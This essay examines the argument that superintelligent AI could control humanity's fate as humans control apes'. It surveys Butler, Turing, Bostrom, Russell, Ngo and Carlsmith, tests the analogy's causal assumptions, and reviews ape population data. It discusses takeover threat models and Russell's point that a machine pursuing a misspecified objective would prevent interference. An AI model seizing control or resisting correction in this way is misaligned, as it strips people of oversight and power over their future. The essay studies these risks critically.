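# The human-chimpanzee analogy for superintelligent AI: what it assumes and how far it holds

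## What the comparison says and who has made it

The human-chimpanzee analogy is an argument about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and gorillas, and the fate of those animals now depends largely on what humans do. According to the argument, if people build machines that are much more intelligent than humans, the fate of humans will depend largely on what the machines do. Some writers call nearly the same argument the "gorilla problem", and others call it the "second species argument".

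The analogy compares humans' relation to chimpanzees or gorillas with a future AI's relation to humans. Both relations are about control of fate, meaning that one party's choices determine whether and how the other lives. The stronger party need not intend harm. A company that fells a forest determines the future of the gorillas in it, though probably nobody at the company wants to hurt them.

The machine in the comparison is a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human performance in nearly all areas that matter. Breadth is important because a pocket calculator outdoes everyone at arithmetic but has no power over people. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Nick Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence* (2014). In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He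 argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good compared the machine with individuals, but humans run the planet collectively, and a machine that outdoes each person separately may or may not outdo billions of people who trade, specialise and write things down.

Apes are the usual choice for the other half because they are close relatives of humans, with similar bodies and very different power. Edoardo Campanella, in a commentary for the Taipei Times (2024), put the genes that humans share with gorillas at almost 98 percent, and chimpanzees are closer still. A gorilla is also much stronger than a person, so muscle can't explain who has the upper hand, and the mind is the obvious candidate. (It isn't the only one. Bostrom lists upright posture and opposable thumbs among the changes that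 separate humans from the ancestor they share with the great apes, though it is the changes in the brain that he calls crucial.)

### Forerunners: Butler and Turing

The worry is older than computers, and it began with a comparison to domestic animals. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that humans were breeding, much as natural selection had bred plants and animals. People kept adding to machines' power to regulate themselves, and he thought this power would one day do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He predicted that over the ages humans would become "the inferior race", and man would be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

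Butler expected machines to treat humans kindly, as humans on the whole treat their horses and dogs, because machines would need humans to feed them, repair them and build their young. His reassurance therefore depends on machines being unable to reproduce without help, and he admitted that they might one day manage it. Near the end of the letter, he called for the immediate destruction of every machine. It's hard to know how much of this he meant, since the letter also looks forward to a fertile union between two steam engines. But people look after horses because horses are useful to them, and gorillas have never been useful to humans in that way. A writer who replaces the horse with a gorilla therefore drops Butler's reason for expecting kind treatment.

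Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, raised the subject on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do," he said, and he asked where that would leave humans. He compared this to the possibility that humans might be "superseded by the pig or the rat", which he said did not worry people because they had lived with pigs and rats for so long without the animals becoming much more intelligent. He considered machines a nearer danger, "remote but not astronomically remote", and thought it would arrive within a thousand years if it arrived at all. Even if people could control the machines by turning off the power at strategic moments, he expected the species to feel humbled.

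In another talk of the same year, Turing went further and said that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control, as in *Erewhon*. He reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. This argument concerns their ability to keep and share what they learn, in addition to how clever each one is to begin with. Turing delivered these remarks with a good deal of irony, and historians still disagree about how seriously he meant them.

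### Bostrom's gorillas

The modern form of the comparison comes from the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), which Bostrom wrote as director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He observes that other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans owe their position on the planet to their cleverer brains. In the sentence people remember, he writes that what happens to gorillas "now depends more on us humans than on the gorillas themselves", and that humanity's future would likewise depend on what a machine superintelligence did. The Oxford Martin School, to which he belonged, used almost the same sentence to promote the book on its page for it.

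Bostrom uses the gorillas to introduce what he calls the control problem, which is how to control what a superintelligence would do. He thinks such a machine is somewhat likely to arrive within the century but gives no more specific forecast. He also notes that humans have an advantage gorillas lacked, since humans get to build the superintelligence.

People who quote Nick Bostrom's comparison between our fate under superintelligence and the gorillas' fate under humans usually leave out two sentences that come shortly before it. In them he writes that humans' "modest advantage in general intelligence" led to language, technology and complex social organisation, and that this advantage "compounded over time" as each generation built on the last. So in the best-known statement of the analogy, human dominance does not come from a difference in brains alone.

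In the book's first chapter, Bostrom calls the changes in brain size and wiring since the common ancestor "relatively minor", but says they let humans pass on information through culture far better than any other species. Farming then brought more people closer together, which produced more ideas and spread them faster. He estimates that a few hundred thousand years ago, humanity needed on the order of a million years to raise its productive capacity by enough to keep one million more people alive. By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and the present world economy grows by that amount every ninety minutes.

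Human brains can't have changed much since 5000 BC, so nearly all of the speed-up from two centuries to ninety minutes must have come from what people accumulated and from how many of them there were. *Second species argument for AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), a 2024 AI Impacts wiki page by Katja Grace and two colleagues, collects versions of the argument and replies to it. It lists the common objection that human dominance may come from communication and stored knowledge rather than individuals' cognitive abilities. Bostrom had already granted much of this. He and the objectors disagree about whether the concession weakens the AI case, which depends on whether a machine would need its own long period of accumulation or could start from what humans have already accumulated.

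### Russell's gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, named the comparison the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes that around ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the lineage that led to humans. He expects that gorillas, if they could tell us, would feel very negative about the outcome, since their species has "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The problem is whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world that contains machines much more intelligent than they are. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* reproduces the passage.

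Gorillas' ancestors produced humans by accident and could not have chosen otherwise, whereas AI companies are building their machines on purpose. Russell's framing therefore makes the human position look more foolish than the gorillas', but also more hopeful, because people who act on purpose can stop or do the job differently.

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (October 2019), an article adapted from the book, Russell used the chimpanzee comparison to rebut Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*. Kelly had argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell first answers that a machine might be better than humans on every dimension that counts. He then argues that, even without that assumption, Kelly's reasoning would imply that humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees, since chimpanzees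 probably have better short-term memory, even for strings of digits. He remarks that this conclusion is cold comfort to the chimpanzees.

This seems to be a good reply to Kelly. One party can control another's fate without beating it at everything, and nobody has to rank minds on a single scale to see that. But the reply leaves open which abilities give one party that control. If memory for digits isn't one of them, some other ability must be, and anyone applying the lesson to AI has to know which.

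Later, in *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) condensed the argument. He reasoned that "our intelligence gives us power over the world and over other species" and that people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, so people face the problem of keeping power, forever, over things more powerful than themselves. He presents Turing's 1951 remark about machines taking control as a natural response to this problem. He is also more careful about terms here, defining power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others. He concedes Kelly's point about scales, at least for machines, whose abilities are so uneven that he expects no single moment when AI overtakes human intelligence.

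Russell sees the comparison as a reason to change how engineers design AI. Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective to pursue. Russell thinks people will almost never write down their objectives completely and correctly, so a competent enough machine will pursue the wrong thing and take steps to prevent anyone from interfering. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. The gorillas can illustrate the loss of power in this account but not its cause, since gorillas never gave humans an objective.

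### The second species argument

*The Economist* ended its review of *Superintelligence* by remarking that "introducing a second intelligent species onto Earth" deserved some hard thinking. Richard Ngo (2020) used a similar phrase to name an argument in *AGI safety from first principles*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of mental tasks humans can.) He writes that intelligence lets humans coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology, and so control the world to a greater extent than any other species. He argues that AIs will eventually surpass humans at "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control". If the AIs are unwilling to obey, humans could then become only the second most powerful "species" and might no longer be able to bring about a worthwhile future.

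This wording improves on the gorilla sentence in two ways. First, it answers, at least in outline, the question Russell's reply to Kelly left open, because it specifies that the capability gap that matters is the gap at the tasks that decide who gets their way. Second, the "if" makes the danger conditional on the AIs being misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with what people want, and Ngo treats this as something to argue for separately. He acknowledges that the short version relies on vague concepts and intuitions, and he spends the rest of a 15,000-word report trying to replace it with four more exact claims.

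Intelligence itself is one of the vague concepts. Ngo defines it by performance on cognitive tasks, which he told a reader in the comments was a rephrasing of a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. The reader objected that if intelligence just means doing well across situations, then more of it is good for its owner by definition, when this should be something we could find out. Ngo agreed that a definition based on mental processes such as planning and abstraction would be more useful, but thought the disagreement was probably unimportant. That may be right for his purposes, but it is less clear for the ape comparison, because if "more intelligent" only means "gets better results", then saying that humans control apes because humans are more intelligent explains very little.

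The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version in his essay *Gentleness and the artificial other* (2 January 2024). The argument has one premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." He immediately warns that "this is very far from airtight logic", but he likes it as an intuition pump, an example meant to bring out a reaction rather than to prove anything. When he has two sentences to explain AI risk, he often uses this argument. He also puts it as "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans."

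Bostrom and Russell start from intelligence and have to argue that it leads to power, which is the step most of their critics attack. Carlsmith skips that step by including the word "powerful" in his premise. This makes his version harder to dispute but also less informative, since anyone who doubts that a superintelligence would be powerful will deny the premise.

Carlsmith has a different complaint, that the comparison describes the meeting of two species entirely as a contest. Much of his essay is about a diver who befriends an octopus, and about how much curiosity and care a new kind of mind might deserve. The essay also discusses Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears for thirteen summers until one of them killed and ate him. Carlsmith wants people to keep both stories in view. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has used the species language in the way that bothers Carlsmith. In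 a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Altman predicts that two species which both want to be dominant "are going to have conflict", and concludes that humans and machines should merge.

The comparison remains in public use, mostly in its short form. Russell was still making it eleven years after Bostrom's preface, when he appeared on Steven Bartlett's podcast The Diary Of A CEO on 4 December 2025. According to its notes, the episode, *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), explains what the "gorilla problem" reveals about a future under superintelligent AI.

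## Writing the comparison out as an argument

Carlsmith warned that the species argument is far from airtight. To find the weak places it helps to number the steps, as AI Impacts did. Slightly rearranged, and with one step left aside for a moment, the argument runs like this:

1. Humans dominate other animals. When people and animals want the same land, people usually get it.
2. Humans dominate because they have superior cognitive abilities.
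3. AI will come to have cognitive abilities superior to those of humans.
4. Therefore humans will lose control over the future to AI.

The step left aside is that the future would then lose most of its value. This doesn't follow from the other steps, since one party can control another's fate and treat it well, so the argument needs a further claim about what AIs would want. Ngo makes one in *AGI safety from first principles*, which replaces the short argument with four claims: (1) people will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans; (2) those AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals; (3) their goals will by default be misaligned; and (4) such AIs would gain control of humanity's future. The ape comparison is relevant mainly to the fourth claim. Ngo says he is most confident in the first, then the fourth, the third and the second, judging each one assuming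 the claims listed before it are true. He is therefore more confident in the claim that the ape comparison supports than in the two about goals, which it doesn't support.

Even without the part about value, steps 1 to 3 don't quite yield step 4. The argument also needs the general rule that any species with superior cognitive abilities will control the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces this pattern of argument to Aristotle. To show that Athens would be wrong to fight Thebes, Aristotle cites an earlier war between the Thebans and the neighbouring Phocians, which went badly for Thebes. He draws from it the rule that fighting neighbours is bad, and applies the rule to Athens. One can read the rule as a conclusion from a single case, or as an unstated premise that needs its own support.

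The rule about cognitive ability seems doubtful when applied to other animals. AI Impacts notes that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any clear sense, and Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, made the same point about gnats. A defender can reply that the rule holds only above some level of ability that elephants don't reach. But humans are the only species known to have reached that level, so the narrower rule is based on one example.

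### How philosophers judge an analogy

An argument by analogy infers that an unfamiliar case shares a feature with a familiar one because the two are alike in other ways. Here the familiar case is humans and apes, the unfamiliar one is AI and humans, and the feature is control. Counting resemblances is a poor way to judge such arguments. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several of them have moons. These resemblances don't support his conclusion without some idea of which ones life depends on, and John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because people knew so little about that.

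The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. In the familiar case, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature being carried over, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the new case. The analogy also fails if the new case is known to lack an essential feature of the familiar one. Physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow, and in Hesse's view that analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved.

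In work published in 2010, Paul Bartha turned this into something closer to a procedure. He first asks for an explicit account of why the familiar case came out as it did, to show which features mattered. He then asks whether the new case is known to lack any of them. On this approach, shared features count only if the cause at work in the first case could also be at work in the second. The fact that an AI shares no genes with anyone matters only if human control over apes depends on genes. Similarly, a chatbot's ability to converse like a person matters only if conversation is part of the cause.

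Hesse's demand for a known cause may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning as they attract the fluid. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still counts his argument as plausible because the correlation was strong. A defender of the ape comparison would have a harder time arguing that intelligence and dominance go together, whatever the reason, because the elephants and moths are evidence that the correlation across animals is weak. Franklin also called for an experiment, and nobody can safely run the corresponding one with a superintelligence. The defender therefore needs to say what the cause was, so step 2 deserves the closest scrutiny.

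### Three versions of the cause

Writers who use the comparison mean at least three different things by step 2:

- **Version A:** smarter individual minds bring control.
- **Version B:** smarter minds bring language and cumulative culture, and those bring control. (Cumulative culture is knowledge and tools that people improve over generations, until no single person could have invented them alone.)
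- **Version C:** whoever is better at the tasks by which control is kept has control.

Version A is what people tend to say aloud. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records four speakers who think the intelligence gap alone makes AI uncontrollable. Their reasoning is that AI will quickly pass human level, that a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent beings, and that humans therefore can't control it or negotiate with it. Culture doesn't come into this. (Twelve speakers gave a different chain, in which the trouble starts with the AI's goals.)

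If version A is right, step 3 is comparatively easy, because an AI only has to outthink a person, but step 2 is harder to defend. Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in present-day America. Alice might struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks sent from across the oceans. Plenty of intelligence went into Bob's power, but it was mostly that of Alice and everyone who lived between them. Grace adds that modern geniuses live more or less like their neighbours, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ.

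Grace uses evidence from chess to question the objection that humans are too alike for such comparisons to show much. About 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale separate the best players from the worst, while an amateur may be only 400 to 2,800 points above someone moving pieces at random. She says these figures are rough, and chess is only one game. Her examples also involve people who share a society, with its laws and shops, which may hide the effects of a large difference in ability between parties who share nothing. Still, anyone who relies on version A has to explain why Alice's case doesn't count against it.

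Version B is Bostrom's account in *Superintelligence*. It already includes culture as a cause of human dominance, so the objection that culture made humans dominant doesn't refute it. Version B adds to step 3 the requirement that the AI have a stock of accumulated knowledge to draw on, either its own or ours. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing that knowledge and at coordinating with one another, and so would be at least as well placed as version A suggests.

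A different objection does apply to version B. The extra intelligence may have mattered mainly because it carried humans across a threshold, such as acquiring language. That would be a one-time gain, so an AI that learned language would catch up with humans without overtaking them. Grace notes that some of the small differences between human and other primate brains may help with communication. If so, those differences are weak evidence of what a further step in intelligence would bring.

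Some writers combine versions A and B without noticing. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) reports that people typically attribute human dominance to general intelligence, which it defines to include language and cumulative cultural learning as well as abstract thought. This definition rules out the objection that human dominance came from culture and had little to do with individual intelligence. But it also makes it harder to see what an AI would need in order to repeat the human success. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by AI Impacts, widens the cause more openly, to "superior cognitive and coordination abilities". This makes step 2 easier to believe but step 3 harder to establish, because the AI must also be better at coordinating.

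Version C goes furthest in that direction. Its wording, which is Ngo's, leaves open where humans got their skill at those tasks. It could have come from brains, books, armies or parliaments. So Alice isn't a problem for version C. The elephants aren't either, because they aren't better than moths at anything that would let them govern moths.

One difficulty with it, though, is that it can be circular, because "better at the tasks by which control is kept" could just mean "ends up in control". A reader made the same complaint about Ngo's definition of intelligence. To avoid this, a defender has to name the tasks beforehand and be able to measure performance on them separately from the outcome. Plausible candidates are scientific research, engineering, military planning, persuasion and running large organisations.

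The other difficulty is that control depends on advantages other than skill. Grace mentions money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness, and an AI might start with little of any of them. She distinguishes two claims. The first is that whoever has more control today tends to have an even larger share tomorrow. The second is that whoever is more intelligent today gains a larger share over time, even if the other party starts with more of everything else. The case for fearing AI depends on something like the second claim, and Grace says she knows of no theoretical reason to expect it. Comparing humans with gorillas today can't show how much skill alone is worth, because humans are also ahead in numbers, land and weapons.

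None of the three versions mentions drive as a possible cause. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo writes that human success also came from a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", without which intelligence would have got humans nowhere. If he is right, a capable AI with no drive of any kind would, by Hesse's and Bartha's standards, lack part of what put humans in charge of gorillas. This is one reason he makes separate claims about agency and goals.

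### The calculator and the word "smarter"

AI Impacts lists the objection that "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term, giving the calculator as an example. Being better at just any cognitive ability is plainly not enough for control, and step 2 doesn't specify which abilities would be enough.

One reply to the calculator example is that a superintelligence would by definition be better than humans at nearly everything. This answers the objection but assumes more than the argument needs, as Russell's reply to Kelly showed. A better reply, using Version C, is that nobody keeps control through arithmetic alone. An AI could be very bad at many things and still be dangerous if it were good enough at strategy, persuasion and engineering.

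Arithmetic contributes to control, since armies and tax offices depend on it, but a calculator's ability benefits the person who uses it. Similarly, a chess program that beats every grandmaster takes nothing from its owner. AI Impacts makes a related point against another argument on its list, observing that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at something. So for version C to show a threat to humans, AIs must perform the relevant tasks in pursuit of their own ends, or at least outside anybody's effective direction. This part of the case depends on Ngo's claim that AIs will be autonomous agents, which is the claim he has least confidence in.

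The second complaint about wording concerns "smarter". In *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, Mike Brock (2026) objects that podcast guests describe what a vastly more intelligent thing would do to us before anyone has established what intelligence means. He grants that the gorilla comparison helps listeners picture helplessness, but says it doesn't establish which capacities would put humans in that position, or how those capacities would turn into power over people who may resist. In the version that annoys him, speakers treat being better at a task as being generally smarter, and being generally smarter as being able to pursue a future of one's own choosing.

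Brock doesn't claim that intelligence is impossible to define, and he cites two definitions. The AI researcher François Chollet equates it with efficiency at acquiring skills, because training and prior knowledge can make a system look more able to generalise than it is. Bostrom, in another paper, uses the word for roughly the capacity to find effective means to an end. A system might do superbly on familiar tasks but be slow to learn unfamiliar ones, so two speakers using different definitions could rank it differently against humans and both be right. Brock adds that we can't tell from either definition whether a system has interests of its own.

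Ngo answered part of this in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. Filan asked him whether intelligence is something one can have more or less of. Ngo admitted that nobody has a precise definition but thought a single scale was a good first approximation. He mentioned a parody paper arguing that machines can't be bigger than humans because size has several dimensions and no single criterion, though machines obviously can be bigger. He also observed that the industrial revolution hugely increased people's ability to harness energy, though it began before anyone had a precise concept of energy.

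This seems right, so the vagueness of "smarter" alone shouldn't be a reason to dismiss the argument. But Brock asked for two things, and a rough scale of intelligence provides only one of them. We can rank one thing above another on such a scale without knowing which controls the other, just as we can know that a crane is bigger than a man without knowing who is operating it.

To connect the argument to power, a defender has to use version C and replace "smarter than us" with "better than us at these tasks", naming the tasks. Brock's complaint about the adjective then no longer applies, but nearly all of the argument now depends on step 3. The defender has to show, for research, strategy, persuasion and so on, that AI will be better than humans, and by enough to outweigh any other advantages humans have.

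The first of Ngo's four claims defines "more intelligent" as much better at using generalisable cognitive skills to understand the world. Understanding the world isn't the same as controlling it, so his fourth claim has to connect the two. He writes that whether misaligned AIs would gain control depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them after release, and how well humans cooperate. The speed of development depends at least partly on the machines' ability, but the other conditions depend largely on what people manage to do, and gorillas had no control over any of the four.

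### Evidence and illustration

People also use the comparison for two purposes, and much of the disagreement about its value seems to come from confusing them. Some offer it as evidence, arguing that what happened to apes should make us think AI is more likely to take control. Others use it to help listeners imagine, perhaps for the first time, being the less capable party.

The second use of the comparison is modest, because it may get somebody to read the premises but doesn't add one. The version of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, sets its premises next to a picture of an orangutan using a stick to get at some juice. The caption contrasts the stick with the tools, structures and coordination by which humans control the orangutan, and includes the question of whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. Carlsmith's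 intuition pump works in the same way.

To count as evidence, the comparison has to meet Hesse's and Bartha's standards and compete with other comparisons. AI Impacts points to relations between countries. Powerful countries arguably control weaker ones, but they don't wipe them out, and most colonised countries have eventually gained independence. Someone who treats apes as data about capability gaps should presumably treat colonies as data too. It isn't obvious which is the better guide. The gap between two countries is tiny compared with the gap between humans and gorillas, and people in a colony can learn whatever the colonisers know. But colonies show that losing control and going extinct are separate outcomes, and the numbered argument only concludes that humans would lose control. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* warns that audiences go astray when they mistake an analogy for something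 the argument depends on.

An analogy can support a claim without proving it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calling a claim "plausible" can mean either that it has some degree of probability or that it has passed a first screening and deserves investigation, without being assigned a probability. Darwin wrote in 1860 that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", which he thought was reason enough to test the hypothesis against a large number of facts. It is reasonable to give the ape comparison this much weight. In one case, a capability gap went along with control over the less capable species' fate, and nobody has shown that the cause of that control must be absent from AI.

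Ngo relies on a similar idea when he separates how likely the second species argument is to be correct from how seriously people should take it. He borrows an illustration from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land within the next century. Even if people doubted the message, and doubted that the aliens were hostile, it would make sense to put a lot of effort into preparing. But Ngo warns against pushing this too far, for instance by claiming that AI safety should remain a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe were much less than 1 percent. He says that most safety researchers think the chance is much higher, and that if it were that low, there would probably be some basic confusion in the concepts and arguments, which people ought to clear up first.

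## Checking the facts: human control over apes and over other animals

The numbered argument starts from the claim that humans dominate other animals. Few people dispute this, but the details affect what the comparison can support, especially how complete the control is and how long humans have had it.

### What humans now decide for apes

Wessling, Whiten and colleagues (2025), in *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures*, estimate that Africa once had one to two million chimpanzees and now has fewer than 460,000. Surveyors count the nests chimpanzees build to sleep in and work out roughly how many animals made them. Better surveys can therefore raise the estimate while the species declines. In 2003 the estimate was 172,700 to 299,700. Humle, Maisels and colleagues (2016), in *Pan troglodytes*, the chimpanzee's entry on the Red List of the International Union for Conservation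 of Nature (IUCN), give figures for four subspecies that total 345,000 to 470,000. One reason for the rise is that the later figures include a large population in the north of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), an area that earlier researchers had considered outside the species' range. The western subspecies has done worst. According to *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region*, it declined by 80 percent between 1990 and 2014, to about 52,800 animals, and has vanished from three of the eleven countries where it used to live.

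Most gorillas are western lowland gorillas. The largest survey of them led to an estimate of more than 360,000 in 2013, about a third more than people had thought. But the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Gorillas and chimpanzees*, which reports this result, adds that gorilla numbers were falling by 2.7 percent a year and that about 80 percent of the apes in the region lived outside protected areas. By the end of 2018, the population had probably shrunk by another 13 percent, according to *African great ape populations by range country*.

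Other gorillas are far scarcer. *Apes Overview* puts the Cross River gorillas of Nigeria and Cameroon at as few as 250 to 300. Grauer's gorilla, which lives only in the eastern DRC, has lost roughly 60 percent of its population in about 20 years, and fewer than 7,000 remain, according to *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). This is a press release from Senckenberg, the German research institution whose scientist Jessi Junker led the assessment.

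Mountain gorillas are the exception. There were fewer than 620 in the 1980s. Surveyors have since found 604 in the Virunga Mountains, where the DRC, Rwanda and Uganda meet, and 459 around Bwindi in Uganda. Virunga National Park's *A recent survey shows continued growth among the world’s last remaining population* gives the world total as 1,063. In Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), a Ugandan official says preliminary data from a new census point to further growth, though the final results aren't ready.

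The Bwindi count is open to question because officials announced it before other scientists had reviewed it, according to The Conversation's *We don’t know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild*. The Virunga count is probably firmer, because 418 of the 604 gorillas belong to groups that are used to people, and staff can follow them every day. Veterinarians treat these gorillas for respiratory disease and free them from snares. The Ugandan official also credits a scheme that gives nearby communities a share of the money tourists pay to see gorillas.

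The assessment that Junker led also concluded that Grauer's gorillas would be worse off now without past conservation and would probably decline rapidly if conservation ended. Mountain gorillas could also quickly lose their recent gains. These two closely related kinds of gorilla live not far apart but have fared in opposite ways, and the difference seems to be due largely to what people did. This is good evidence for Bostrom's sentence about gorillas. It also means that human control includes the power to rescue, though whether an AI would want to rescue anyone is a separate question.

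### Harm without a plan

Very little of the damage to apes comes from people wanting fewer of them. In Gorilla Journal (2026), Isabel Ordaz-Nemeth and Aime Mizero Bazina summarise the threats reported at 69 gorilla sites between 2015 and 2025. Hunting was the most widespread, followed by logging, agriculture and mining.

Hunters kill chimpanzees on purpose, but Humle and colleagues say that they mostly do so when they happen to meet one, and that wire snares set for other animals catch chimpanzees too. Logging makes this worse. Much of Central Africa was roadless forest until the mid-1990s. Since then governments have assigned nearly all the dry-ground forest outside protected areas in the central chimpanzee's range to logging companies, whose roads let hunters into the forest and give them a way to get the meat to towns. Oil palm may be the next threat, since 42.3 percent of the African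 apes' range is suitable for growing it. Some killing is hostile, as when farmers poison chimpanzees that raid their crops, but in most of these cases people harm apes in the course of getting timber, meat or farmland.

Apes aren't unusual in this respect. According to Mongabay's *Africa’s monitored wildlife populations declined 80% since 1970, new report says* (2026), the populations that scientists track on the continent have declined by an average of 80 percent since 1970. (This is an average across populations, so it doesn't mean that four-fifths of the animals have gone.)

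Human control is also quite incomplete, which the short form of the analogy leaves out. Every country with wild chimpanzees forbids killing them, yet poaching is still the greatest threat to most wild chimpanzees. The Itombwe Nature Reserve in the eastern DRC has 40 staff for 5,372 square kilometres, in a region where armed groups operate. Its rangers removed 721 traps in 2025, but their patrols covered only about a fifth of the reserve.

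Ape populations can shrink even where they are well protected. Gombe National Park in Tanzania had about 150 chimpanzees when Jane Goodall began studying them in 1960 and about 77 in 2024. eTurboNews' *Tanzania’s Iconic Gombe Chimpanzees Plunge Nearly 50 Percent Since Jane Goodall’s Era* reports that disease accounts for more than half of the recorded deaths there, and fights between chimpanzee communities for about a fifth. Human settlements and farms have isolated the park, which probably makes both problems worse, but nobody intended the decline, and the park's managers are trying to stop it. In Gabon and Congo, Ebola has killed great numbers of apes in largely intact forest.

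The fate of apes depends mostly on what humans do, but humans as a group don't get the result they say they want, because loggers, hunters, ministries and militias act separately. Judging by the ape case, one group can determine another's future without being united or having a policy about it.

### How recent the control is

Chimpanzees and gorillas lived alongside humans for a very long time before any of this happened. Many of the early dates below are approximate, and researchers argue over several of them:

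- About 300,000 years ago: the oldest fossils that researchers usually assign to *Homo sapiens*, from Morocco.
- About 50,000 years ago, perhaps earlier: people reach Australia, and most of its largest animals die out, including a relative of the wombat as big as a rhinoceros.
- About 40,000 years ago: Neanderthals disappear, a few thousand years after modern humans spread through Europe.
- Roughly 13,000 to 11,000 years ago: North America loses its mammoths, mastodons and giant ground sloths.
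- About 12,000 to 11,000 years ago: farming begins in south-west Asia. The whole human population is probably a few million.
- About 5,000 years ago: people in Mesopotamia live in cities and begin to write.
- Late 1700s: industry takes off in Britain. The world has about a billion people by 1800 or so, and more than eight billion today.
- Since about 1980: surveyors record steep declines in apes.

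The last date depends partly on when people started counting apes. Scientific American describes an early warning from a team led by Peter Walsh, which found that Gabon's apes had declined by 56 percent between the early 1980s and 2002. Apes must have declined before that, at least in West Africa, where farmers had cleared much of the forest. But the roads and cheap guns that are now emptying the more remote forests of apes are recent. Humans have had close to their present control over apes for perhaps a few centuries, and in much of Central Africa for only a few decades.

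David Chapman, a former AI researcher, uses this timing against the analogy in his book *Better without AI*, in a passage that a commenter quotes on the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. He writes that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". He thinks that technologies that gave people much power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and that the gains since the industrial revolution were almost certainly not due to increases in innate intelligence. Anyone who inferred greater power directly from greater intelligence would have predicted human dominance about a quarter of a million years too early.

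Defenders can answer that Chapman underrates foragers, who were more powerful than chimpanzees even before they had writing, cities or metal tools. By the time anyone planted a crop, foragers had settled every continent except Antarctica, from deserts to the Arctic, while chimpanzees live only in a band of Africa between Senegal and Tanzania. Foragers also seem to have helped wipe out many of the largest animals on Earth, and Neanderthals died out soon after meeting them.

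The strength of this reply depends partly on what caused the extinctions, which is disputed. Some researchers blame hunting and others blame the changing climate at the end of the last ice age. The evidence for hunting is that the losses came at different times on different continents, often after people arrived, and that many of the same animals had survived earlier warm periods. Africa, where large animals had lived with humans and their ancestors all along, kept more of them. The clearest case is New Zealand, where the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, disappeared within a couple of centuries of the first settlers' arrival around 1300. But those settlers were Polynesian gardeners who had crossed an ocean, so their example is little evidence of what foragers could do.

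The Neanderthals are an awkward example too. Their brains were about as large as ours, and nobody knows whether they were less intelligent. They lived in small, scattered groups. They also interbred with modern humans, which is why most people outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA. Modern humans did not win every time, either. People with modern skeletons lived in what is now Israel around 100,000 years ago, and Neanderthals lived in the same region tens of thousands of years later. If brains and bodies alone decided such contests, it is hard to explain why modern humans later succeeded.

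In the comments beneath the forum post, one person doubted that people of this period, who went so long without farming or writing, would look much more intelligent to us than chimpanzees. Another asked why it took them 100,000 years to work out how plants grow. A third replied that this badly underestimates hunter-gatherers, who had to learn from one another how to cook, grind and otherwise prepare their food. That seems right, though learning from others is also what Chapman means by culture.

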